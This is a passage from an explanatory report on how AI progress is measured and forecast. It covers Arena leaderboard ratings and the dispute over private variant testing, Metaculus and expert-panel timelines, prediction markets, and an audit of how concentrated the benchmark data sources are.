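Stanford HAI also expresses gaps as percentages, such as a 3.4% lead (49 points) for the best closed model over the best open-weight one. These percentages mean very little because Arena adds 1,000 to every rating to make the numbers resemble chess ratings, a change it calls purely cosmetic. Without the extra 1,000 points, the same lead would be 11%. The win rate is more useful, and the formula predicts that the closed model should win 57% of comparisons.

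Small leads take many votes to establish. If two models were compared only with each other and no votes were ties, confirming a 22-point lead with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,000 votes, and an 8-point lead more than 7,000. Arena therefore publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position and treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap, but headlines about a new number one usually omit the ranges.

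### What the votes measure

In slides about the project, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Arena's votes measure how satisfied the site's visitors are with answers to questions they choose to ask. These visitors are self-selected, not a random sample of the public or of AI users, and nobody checks whether they can tell a correct answer from a persuasive one.

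Arena's users ask an odd mixture of questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) notes that the users lean towards software developers, and that one sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mixture also changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian could have climbed the ranking without improving.

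Arena corrects for some biases in its votes. Its main text ranking adjusts for style, because people tend to favor long, neatly formatted answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns in September 2025. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, and found two new biases in them. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

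Votes are also a poor guide to how fast the frontier is moving. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023, has an Arena rating of 1,322. Based on their ratings, Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in March 2026, should beat it only 74% of the time. Yet METR estimates that the length of tasks models can complete rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Both measures can be accurate, because many everyday questions are easy enough for either model to answer well. Arena has tried to address this with an Expert leaderboard, which uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts.

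### Llama 4

In April 2025, an experimental Llama 4 model that Meta had tuned for conversation did very well on Arena, just as Meta released a different version. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized. Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, added the released version to the site and promised to update its rules.

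Critics also accused Meta of using specialized variants to climb the rankings and said it might have trained on benchmark questions. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed this. The mismatch itself is not in doubt, and Arena's rules were vague enough for Meta to interpret them differently than Arena did.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Three weeks later, Singh and her co-authors argued that the Llama 4 episode was part of a wider problem. Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, led the research. The researchers disclosed that several of them worked there and that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few comparisons.

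"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, combines several sources covering two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing in secret, the researchers also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each unnamed model who had made it. Models can answer this wrongly, so the counts of secretly tested models are approximate.

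Singh and colleagues attributed 27 privately tested model variants to Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic groups. A company could test many variants this way, see their ratings and publish only the best.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports large differences in how often models appeared in Arena's comparisons. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. More appearances mean more data, because a company that runs its own model sees every prompt sent to it. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received an estimated 29.7%.

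To measure how much this data helped, the researchers trained three versions of a small model, with Arena conversations as 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with another AI as the judge. Against a rival model from Meta, the three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena data helped with Arena-style questions but didn't improve the model's general knowledge.

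Arena had stopped or almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, but officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88–89% of open models and 80% of closed ones. A model that voters no longer see keeps a rating based on old questions and opponents. In simulations, removing one model while the mix of questions was changing was enough to reorder the others.

### The best of 27

Choosing the best result from many private tests inflates a rating even if all the model variants are equally good. Suppose their true rating is 1,400. By chance, some measured ratings will be above 1,400 and others below, and the company will publish the highest. With independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of 27 ratings will be about two standard errors too high on average.

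A rating's standard error depends on the number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a win rate is 0.5 ÷ √n for *n* votes, and each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points. The rating's standard error is therefore about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants | Average excess in standard errors | Points after 3,000 votes | Points after 1,000 votes |
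|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

If 27 identical models received 1,000 votes each, luck alone would raise the top scorer's rating by as many points as separated first place from fourth in March 2026.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can use noise alone to raise its published score if it can publish the higher result and withhold the lower one.

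The researchers' simulation suggested a much larger effect. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena points out that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena ran its own simulation with real votes and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 points for the same case, which is close to Arena's figure, so Arena seems to be right about the size of the gain from luck.

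Real variants aren't identical, though. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is also 10, the best of 27 will seem about 28 points better than the average variant. Half of that lead would be real and half luck, and more votes would remove only the luck. Arena sees no problem with the real half, because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the real half is an advantage in pleasing Arena's voters, and the training experiment suggests that a model can get better at this without much effect on anything else. A competitor that tests only one version gets none of the 28 points.

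### Arena's reply

In its response, Arena denied having an unstated policy or favoring large companies. It had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, any company could submit as many variants as Arena had room for, and Cohere itself had tested nine in early 2025, counting image models. But Arena promised to "explicitly state" that companies could test several variants at once, which suggests its rules had not made this clear.

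Arena disputed a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about whether "open" includes models with open weights only. The researchers gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with open weights only, a total of 38.6%.

Arena's criticism of the training experiment was stronger. The researchers described the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%, but they measured it on ArenaHard with an AI judge, not on Arena with human voters. They had anticipated this objection, noting that ArenaHard scores track Arena's rankings very closely. That is true across models in general, but may not be for a model trained on Arena's own conversations. Nobody has shown how many points such training adds on the live site.

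Arena also defended showing the best models more often, saying it improves visitors' experience. This is a sensible way to run a website, but it gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later in 2025, still reports that one provider tested 27 private variants.

### Which criticisms still hold

Arena has since changed many of its rules. The table compares the original criticisms with Arena's most recent policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

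| Criticism in 2025 | Rule in 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can test many variants and release the best | Still allowed, with no stated limit, and only the company sees the results | Yes |
| Luck inflates the published score | Arena labels the score "preliminary" until it has enough new votes | Partly |
| The tested model may not be the released one | For early public releases, companies must confirm in writing that the two are identical | Mostly resolved |
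| Arena retires models silently | Arena keeps a public list | Resolved |
| Some models appear far more often | Usually equal chances, with exceptions, and ratings weighted to compensate | Partly |
| Large companies get more data | Arena shares conversations from private tests with the company | Yes |

Arena labels some scores provisional to account for luck, and its rule for doing so now covers more models but is less specific. Under LMArena's earlier policy, a score was provisional only if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and the label stayed until the model had 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, the label has applied after any anonymous test, but the policy no longer says how many new votes are needed to remove it. Arena has also lowered its guideline for listing a model from about 3,000 votes to at least 1,000, so luck can affect a model's early scores more.

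If the old votes still count, new votes reduce the error but don't remove it. A 13-point error from 3,000 votes falls to about 6 points after 3,000 more. Arena could remove the error by discarding every vote from before the release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards. Arena gave no reason for this in its changelog.

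Weighting the votes stops frequent appearances from distorting the ratings, but it can't give smaller companies the conversations they never received.

Outsiders can check more than they could in 2025. LMArena released the code that calculates the rankings, and Arena publishes some of its votes. But Singh and her co-authors found that the public data left out comparisons involving private models, which are needed to count variants. To learn whether any company still tests 27 variants at once, an outsider would have to question unnamed models again. Arena could resolve this by printing the number of private variants beside each published score. Companies would then have to explain why they tested so many, and would get credit for testing only one.

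### Selling tests to the companies it ranks

Arena became a company in April 2025, the same month as the Llama 4 dispute. The next month it raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation (Bort, 2026, *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*), and in January 2026 it raised another $150 million. In October 2026 it raised $200 million more at a $3.1 billion valuation (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

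Arena's main product is private evaluation. Customers, including companies whose models Arena ranks, pay for its users' ratings and feedback on their models, which would be hard to collect alone. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualized revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a page for investors, says Arena has run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and warns that even the appearance of bias could damage Arena's business.

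Arena is therefore far less financially independent than Epoch AI, which is funded mostly by donations. Its evidence is more independent than its funding, because the public casts the votes and no company can simply report its own score. But Arena decides which votes to filter out, how often each model appears and which adjustments to make, and small choices can matter when the top three models are within nine points of each other. Nothing suggests that Arena has made these choices to please a customer.

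The private tests are a more direct concern. A company that buys more of them gets more chances to pick a variant that scored well by luck, and more data on what voters like. This can give it an advantage on the public leaderboard even if Arena treats every published model the same way.

Arena has strong reasons to protect its reputation, since a ranking that customers could buy would soon be worthless to them. It also funds academic research on AI evaluation. This could improve its methods, but some of the people best qualified to criticize Arena may then depend on it for money.

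### A commercial index without voters

Artificial Analysis, another company, ranks models by test scores instead of votes. Its Intelligence Index is a single number that combines results from benchmarks, many of them in mathematics, science and programming. The company also compares models' prices and speeds. It earns money from subscriptions and from private benchmarking for businesses.

The index is more useful to someone who needs correct answers, because checking a physics solution against an answer key is more reliable than asking for a visitor's first impression. Arena is more useful for judging tone, clarity and helpfulness, which have no answer key. Test scores can also bunch together, as ratings do. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected scores from Artificial Analysis and other sources and found that the top five models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3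 percentage points of each other.

Artificial Analysis and Arena both do business with firms that have an interest in their results, but the easiest way to gain an unfair advantage is different for each. A developer can practice on public benchmarks as often as it likes without Artificial Analysis knowing. It can practice on Arena's voters only through Arena, so Arena knows how many attempts each company made and could publish the number.

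## Forecasting platforms, expert panels and prediction markets

Forecasting platforms, expert panels and prediction markets collect people's beliefs about what AI will do next, whereas Arena's visitors vote on existing models. Dashboards of these forecasts usually show the median answer, which reflects one group's opinion on one question.

A group's median forecast can move because its members have seen new evidence, but also because the members or the question have changed. Suppose five people expect a milestone in 2029, 2030, 2031, 2035 and 2040. The median is 2031. If two newcomers answer 2036 and 2038, the median moves to 2035, although nobody has changed their mind.

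### Metaculus's question on general AI

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked users of Metaculus to predict the date of the first single AI system that could do four things:

- Pass a two-hour conversation test, with text, images and audio, in which human judges try to expose it as a computer.
- Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic equipment.
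- Average at least 90% on a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt.

The third condition used to be stricter. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, also requires at least 75% in every subject. By March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded the wording, the condition required only a minimum average. A system that averages 93% but gets 70% in law would fail the old version and pass the new one. The change probably had little effect on the forecast date, because AI was already very good at this test. Metaculus resolved an earlier question about the same test, isinlor's (2020) *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields*, with a date in June 2025.

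Manifold's copy lists three ways to settle the main question: a public demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts of his choice. An AI company could therefore settle it with an announcement that Metaculus found credible.

The criteria are also an odd measure of general intelligence. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls them too strict, because robotics lags behind other abilities, and too loose, because they include no long projects or new scientific ideas. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Traders in Manifold's tiny market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%.

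Metaculus also has a question with an easier target, "weakly general AI". The medians have moved in both directions:

| Date of reading | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | August 2027 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | June 2028 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |

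Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,499 forecasters at the first reading and about 1,800 by October 2025, so newcomers could explain some of the move from 2030 to 2033. Fewer than 100 people joined between the last two readings, so most of the later move back to 2030 probably came from people revising their answers.

Forecasters had plenty of new evidence. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a sudden change of mood after Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents much more useful, followed by rapid revenue growth and a mathematical breakthrough. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that everyone on its list who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Metaculus's median date for general AI, however, slipped by five months between March and June before moving more than two years earlier.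 Perhaps many users rarely return to a question that won't be scored for decades.

The spread of opinion is much wider than these movements. In the Metaculus reading from the second half of 2026, the middle half of the forecast for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

Participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) are selected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey that collects forecasts every month. The participants include more than 300 experts, among them AI scientists, economists and people from industry and policy research, as well as 60 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events) and 1,400 members of the public.

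The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026. Its milestone was a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute first asked how likely it was that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, and then when they would agree, assuming they did.

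The median expert gave an 80% chance that the milestone happens this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a 50% date of 2047. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore only 40% (80% times 50%), though people often quote 2050 as the year by which experts think the milestone is as likely as not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in about 2057. This is a rough figure, because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

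The panel will also decide whether its own forecast came true. This avoids arguments over borderline cases, but makes the result depend on who is still on the panel and how they read the definition. A footnote in the institute's post describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

For an earlier question of this kind, panelists predicted how the panel would later judge AI progress by 2030, but the institute first reported their answers as ordinary probabilities. Someone who expects 23% of a panel to choose a scenario doesn't necessarily think the scenario has a 23% chance of happening. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out.

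LEAP can, however, check whether the same people have changed their minds. In 2025 and 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so these increases can't be due to new members joining.

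### Why the dates are so far apart

Metaculus's 2030 forecast and LEAP's 2050 forecast answer different questions. The Metaculus question requires one system to pass four tests once. The LEAP question requires AI to be better than strong professionals in every office occupation, affordable, and widely recognized as such. The *AI 2027* team forecasts something narrower than either, the Automated Coder, as Lifland and colleagues explain.

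Small differences in wording can change forecasts substantially. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers described by 80,000 Hours, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating all occupations, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079. These answers are hard to reconcile, because occupations are made up of tasks.

The choice of forecasters has a similarly large effect on the forecast. Entrants in a survey at the end of 2024, most of them junior AI professionals, gave a median date of 2030 for nearly the same "every task" milestone that the researchers had put at 2047. The two surveys were about a year apart, which probably explains only part of the 17-year difference. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave general AI, as Metaculus defines it, a 25% chance of arriving by 2048.

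Averaging a group's answers also hides disagreement within it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how close a probability was to what happened:

**Brier score = (p − o)²**

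Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a bold forecaster gives each of four events a 95% chance, and a cautious forecaster gives each of the same events a 70% chance.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average if three of four happen | Average if all four happen |
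|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (95%) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.23 | 0.0025 |
| Cautious (70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

If only three of the four events happen, the cautious forecaster wins because a single mistake badly hurts the bold one's score, but if all four happen, the bold forecaster wins easily. Four questions are therefore far too few to show who is better.

Forecasters' scores can be very close even over many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews a test on 177 Metaculus questions in which a language model scored 0.0999 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). The model beat the crowd, with 0.0934, only after a statistical adjustment that the researchers didn't apply to the crowd. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters have since caught up with the best people on ordinary questions, but that both people and AIs keep underestimating AI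 progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a set of famous mathematical problems) by the end of the year. AI seems to have solved one in September, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If so, the 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

Long-range questions give forecasters almost no feedback on their accuracy. Barnett's question opened in 2020 and is due to close in 2199. If AI meets the criteria in 2030, its forecasters will have waited ten years for one result. Researchers can look at forecasters' records on short-range questions instead, but someone who is good at predicting next year's elections may not be good at predicting the arrival of a new technology.

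### The AI 2025 survey

A survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, gave a faster test. It asked people around the end of 2024 to predict AI progress during 2025, and 413 of them appeared on its leaderboard. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
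|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

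The group forecast benchmark scores well, helped by news that arrived while the survey was open. Two-thirds of the forecasters answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best SWE-bench score to 72% and the best FrontierMath score to 24%. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but the 2025 scores came from the version of the benchmark that Epoch later found to be full of errors.

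Revenue was almost twice the forecast. The starting value, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, was out of date, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. OpenAI dropped one category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question. It raised its ratings in the other three, where the median forecasts had put the chances at 60%, 30% and 65%. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much about the forecasters, but the design has a weakness because OpenAI's own decisions settled all four questions.

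People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well on a year of benchmark forecasts as those who expected it later, so the scores didn't show which group was right about the longer term.

Forecasters elsewhere gave different answers to the same questions. Only 15 people answered the FrontierMath question on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, and their combined forecast was 66%.

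The survey's grading wasn't fully independent. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose the scoring method and decided the results, so he kept his own entry anonymous. Three of his colleagues came 10th, 16th and 41st, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Most of the answers were published numbers, so he had little room to favor his colleagues.

LEAP's panelists have been too cautious so far. In the spring of 2026, they predicted METR's longest time horizon at 80% success for the end of the year. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

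Todd finds the same pattern in revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd chose which forecasts to review and had argued in 2025 that AI could arrive soon, so he isn't a neutral judge. He does credit forecasters with correctly expecting little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

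### Betting on a leaderboard

Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events, ran a market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of October 2025. According to the rules reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October*, the winner would be the company whose model had the highest score, without Arena's correction for style, on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 October. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically would win.

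These rules leave little room for dispute, but they define "best" as a score on one website. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* describes a similar market that used the scores with the style correction, so the two markets could have named different companies as having the "best" model at the same time. Markets also treat ties differently. When Google and OpenAI shared first place in January 2025, Polymarket's rule would have paid only those who bet on Google, while Manifold (2025) promised to name joint winners in its own version.

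The markets also inherit Arena's faults. If the top models are only a few points apart, chance variation in the votes or a company's private testing could decide who gets paid. Chance affects new models most, because their scores are based on relatively few votes. Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model this year* lists a bet, with $189,000 in trades, on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter the leaderboard with at least 1,540 points.

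Traders in turn have a reason to interfere with Arena. The xAI part of the October market had 1,636 traders and $240,000 in trades, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31*. Anyone can vote on Arena for free, and Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* warns that a trader with no link to the company behind a model could use bots to raise that model's ranking. Castle sells bot protection, so it has an interest in people taking the threat seriously, and traders' motive doesn't show that any have done this.

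Employees of AI companies have another advantage because Arena shows companies the results of their private tests before the public sees them. Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, reports suspicions that one Polymarket account belongs to someone with inside information from Google, but adds that unusually successful trading doesn't prove what a trader knew.

Markets with vaguer rules can lead to disputes over the outcome. One of Polymarket's best-known disputes was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first settled as "yes" and then changed to "no" after nine days of disputes. Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on such cases. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the total trading in disputed Polymarket events at about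 $972 million. A market on whether AI had become "generally intelligent" could easily end in a similar dispute, which helps explain why traders bet on Arena scores instead.

### Who pays for the forecasts

Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, and runs tournaments and private forecasting sites for clients. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute have both received grants from Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main donor. Neither depends on AI companies as Arena does, but a change in Coefficient Giving's priorities could affect Epoch's index, Metaculus and LEAP at the same time.

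Polymarket relies on investors. In October 2025, Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to invest up to $2 billion in it. Those investors benefit from heavy trading, which unclear questions can also attract. The suit market attracted $242 million in trades, more than half of it after the date the market should have settled.

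## An audit of the evidence behind progress charts

LEAP's panelists forecast METR's time horizon, and Polymarket's traders bet on Arena's scores, so neither group adds a new measurement of what models can do. Costa tried to find out directly how few separate measurements such forecasts rest on. Costa had planned to forecast AI milestones, but the public data could support the forecast only with strong assumptions, so Costa audited the data instead.

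### A frozen sample of 62 systems

The audit covers 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, and uses the public record as it stood on 12 August 2026. The fixed date lets others repeat the calculations even after METR or Epoch AI revises its figures. Costa recorded 144 events: 62 model releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 others, such as corrections and findings of contamination.

Costa chose systems that were important or that had the records the planned forecast needed, so the percentages describe this sample and not the whole field. The audit also has a single author, and another person might have classified some events differently. Costa published the tables and code, and reports no outside funding and no financial interest in the organizations discussed.

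The audit checks whether the same systems have both compute and capability figures, whether scores on an old version of a benchmark convert cleanly to a new one, and how many separate sources the numbers come from.

### Two sets of data that barely overlap

A common way to forecast AI is to estimate how capability rises with training compute, project the growth of compute and read off a date. This requires systems for which both numbers are public. Costa found seven. The audit's totals imply this breakdown:

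| | Compute estimate only | METR horizon only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed systems (27) | 1 | 19 | 7 |
| Open-weight systems (35) | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Every system in the sample has at least one of the two numbers, so the main problem is that too few have both. METR's time horizons cover nearly all the closed systems and none of the open-weight ones.

The 19 missing compute figures include those for every closed system from 2026, so they aren't missing at random. Anyone who fits a trend line to the seven complete cases therefore has to assume that the newest models turn compute into longer horizons at the same rate as older ones. If companies have since found better training methods, the line will give the wrong date, and the sample has no 2026 cases that could reveal the mistake.

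The gap may not close by itself. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much AI companies disclose. More published compute figures wouldn't necessarily mean more independent sources. Costa took most compute figures from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, but the Our World in Data series is a processed version of Epoch's.

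### Sixteen sources worth fewer than two

Of the 144 events, 71 are measurements of some kind, and 52 of those (73%) come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. To summarize the concentration, Costa used the Herfindahl index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of each source's share *s*:

**H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

METR supplied 52 of the 71 measurements, a share of 0.732. The concentration index is the sum of the sources' squared shares, and METR's share contributes 0.536. The other fifteen sources supplied 19 measurements between them and add only about 0.006, for a total of 0.542. About 1.85 equally important sources would give the same concentration (1 ÷ 0.542). If all sixteen sources had contributed equally, the index would have been 0.0625.

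The figure of 52 is twice the number of systems with METR horizons, and each system has both a 50% and an 80% horizon. Costa therefore seems to have counted two results per model, although METR reads both from the same fitted curve. Counting each model once would raise the equivalent number of sources to about 2.9, but the evidence would still be concentrated, with METR supplying 26 of 45 measurements, or 58%.

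The sample was chosen partly for a study of compute and capability, so METR was also bound to feature heavily in it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks from Epoch's public database, a larger collection with a wider range of sources. Epoch produced 23% of the scores by running the tests itself, outside leaderboards supplied 34%, and the models' developers supplied 26%. The remaining 17% had no clear source. METR's dominance is therefore probably specific to measurements of long tasks, and readers who want ordinary benchmark scores have more sources to choose from.

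Zhu's data rely on ten older benchmarks to link the scores of early models to those of recent ones. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on these ten, compared with 19% on the rest, and six of the ten showed signs consistent with contamination. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two of Zhu's three statistical methods, it roughly halved the contribution of rising capability to the measured fall in AI prices. Under the third, the effect was smaller and could have been zero. Trackers with similar rankings can therefore give different estimates of how fast models are improving.

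### Converting old scores into new ones

When METR replaced its first set of tasks with version 1.1, it tested some models on both. These shared models form a bridge between the versions, and a regression estimates how to cross it:

**log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon) + error**

If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time doesn't change. If β is above 1, it spreads the models further apart, so progress looks faster.

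Costa estimated a slope of 1.206 from seven shared systems, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model whose horizon doubled on the old tasks would show a 2.3-fold rise on the new ones. Doubling times should shrink by the same factor of 1.206, so METR's old figures of 165 and 109 days would become 137 and 90, close to the 131 and 89 days METR published for version 1.1. The change of tasks alone would therefore produce nearly all of the apparent speedup between the two versions.

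The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The interval runs from a 2% to a 28% reduction in doubling time with the new tasks. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Using only GPT-4 and GPT-5, two of the models METR tested on both versions, would give a slope of 1.47. The regression also treats the old horizons as exact, but random error in them usually makes the estimated slope too flat.

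A 10% change in slope would be worth detecting because, over six doublings, it would turn a 64-fold improvement on the old tasks into a 97-fold improvement on the new ones. But the interval implies a standard error of about 0.072, so a true slope of 1.10 would be only 1.4 standard errors from 1, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Costa calculates that with 31 shared systems, as noisy and as widely spread as the original seven, a 10% change would be detected four times in five. The standard error would fall to about 0.034, putting a slope of 1.10 nearly three standard errors from 1. Fewer systems might be enough if they were chosen to cover the whole range of scores.

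Costa's other example links MMLU, the general knowledge test, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and would need 23 systems instead of the six available. The slope also depends on the scale. It is 0.976 with log-odds, which suggests no stretching, but 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with logarithms. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options, so part of any difference may come from testing different abilities. An analyst who joins two such tests into one chart should state the scale and show the result on another.

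### From a company's release to a scorecard

Most of the trackers covered so far fit into one chain, in which each step uses results from earlier ones.

| Step | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A company launches a model and reports its scores | The company's own choices |
| Benchmark | METR's tasks, FrontierMath | Access to the model and, for FrontierMath, OpenAI's money |
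| Index | Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores from many benchmarks |
| Forecast | The *AI 2027* authors' updates, LEAP | METR's horizons, Epoch's index, company revenue |
| Scorecard | *AI 2027 Tracker* | METR's horizons and the authors' own grades |

A mistake at an early step can affect many later results. FrontierMath's wrong answers, for example, affected both Epoch's index and the AI 2025 forecasting survey. The index combines many benchmarks, so a bad one affects it less than it would affect a forecast that depends on that benchmark alone.

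Some of the cross-checks are circular. Naam's criticism of METR's chart relied on horizons reconstructed from Epoch's index. Zhu uses Epoch's index as an outside check on a capability scale built from Epoch's own collection of scores. Costa's audit also depends on the same sources, since its compute figures come mainly from Epoch and its horizons from METR.

The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate if *n* trackers are equally accurate and every pair has errors with the same correlation *r*:

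**equivalent number of independent trackers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Three trackers whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide only as much evidence as 1.15 trackers with unrelated errors, so the second and third add almost nothing. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI trackers, and it surely varies between pairs. Arena's votes and METR's tasks, for example, have little in common beyond the models they evaluate.

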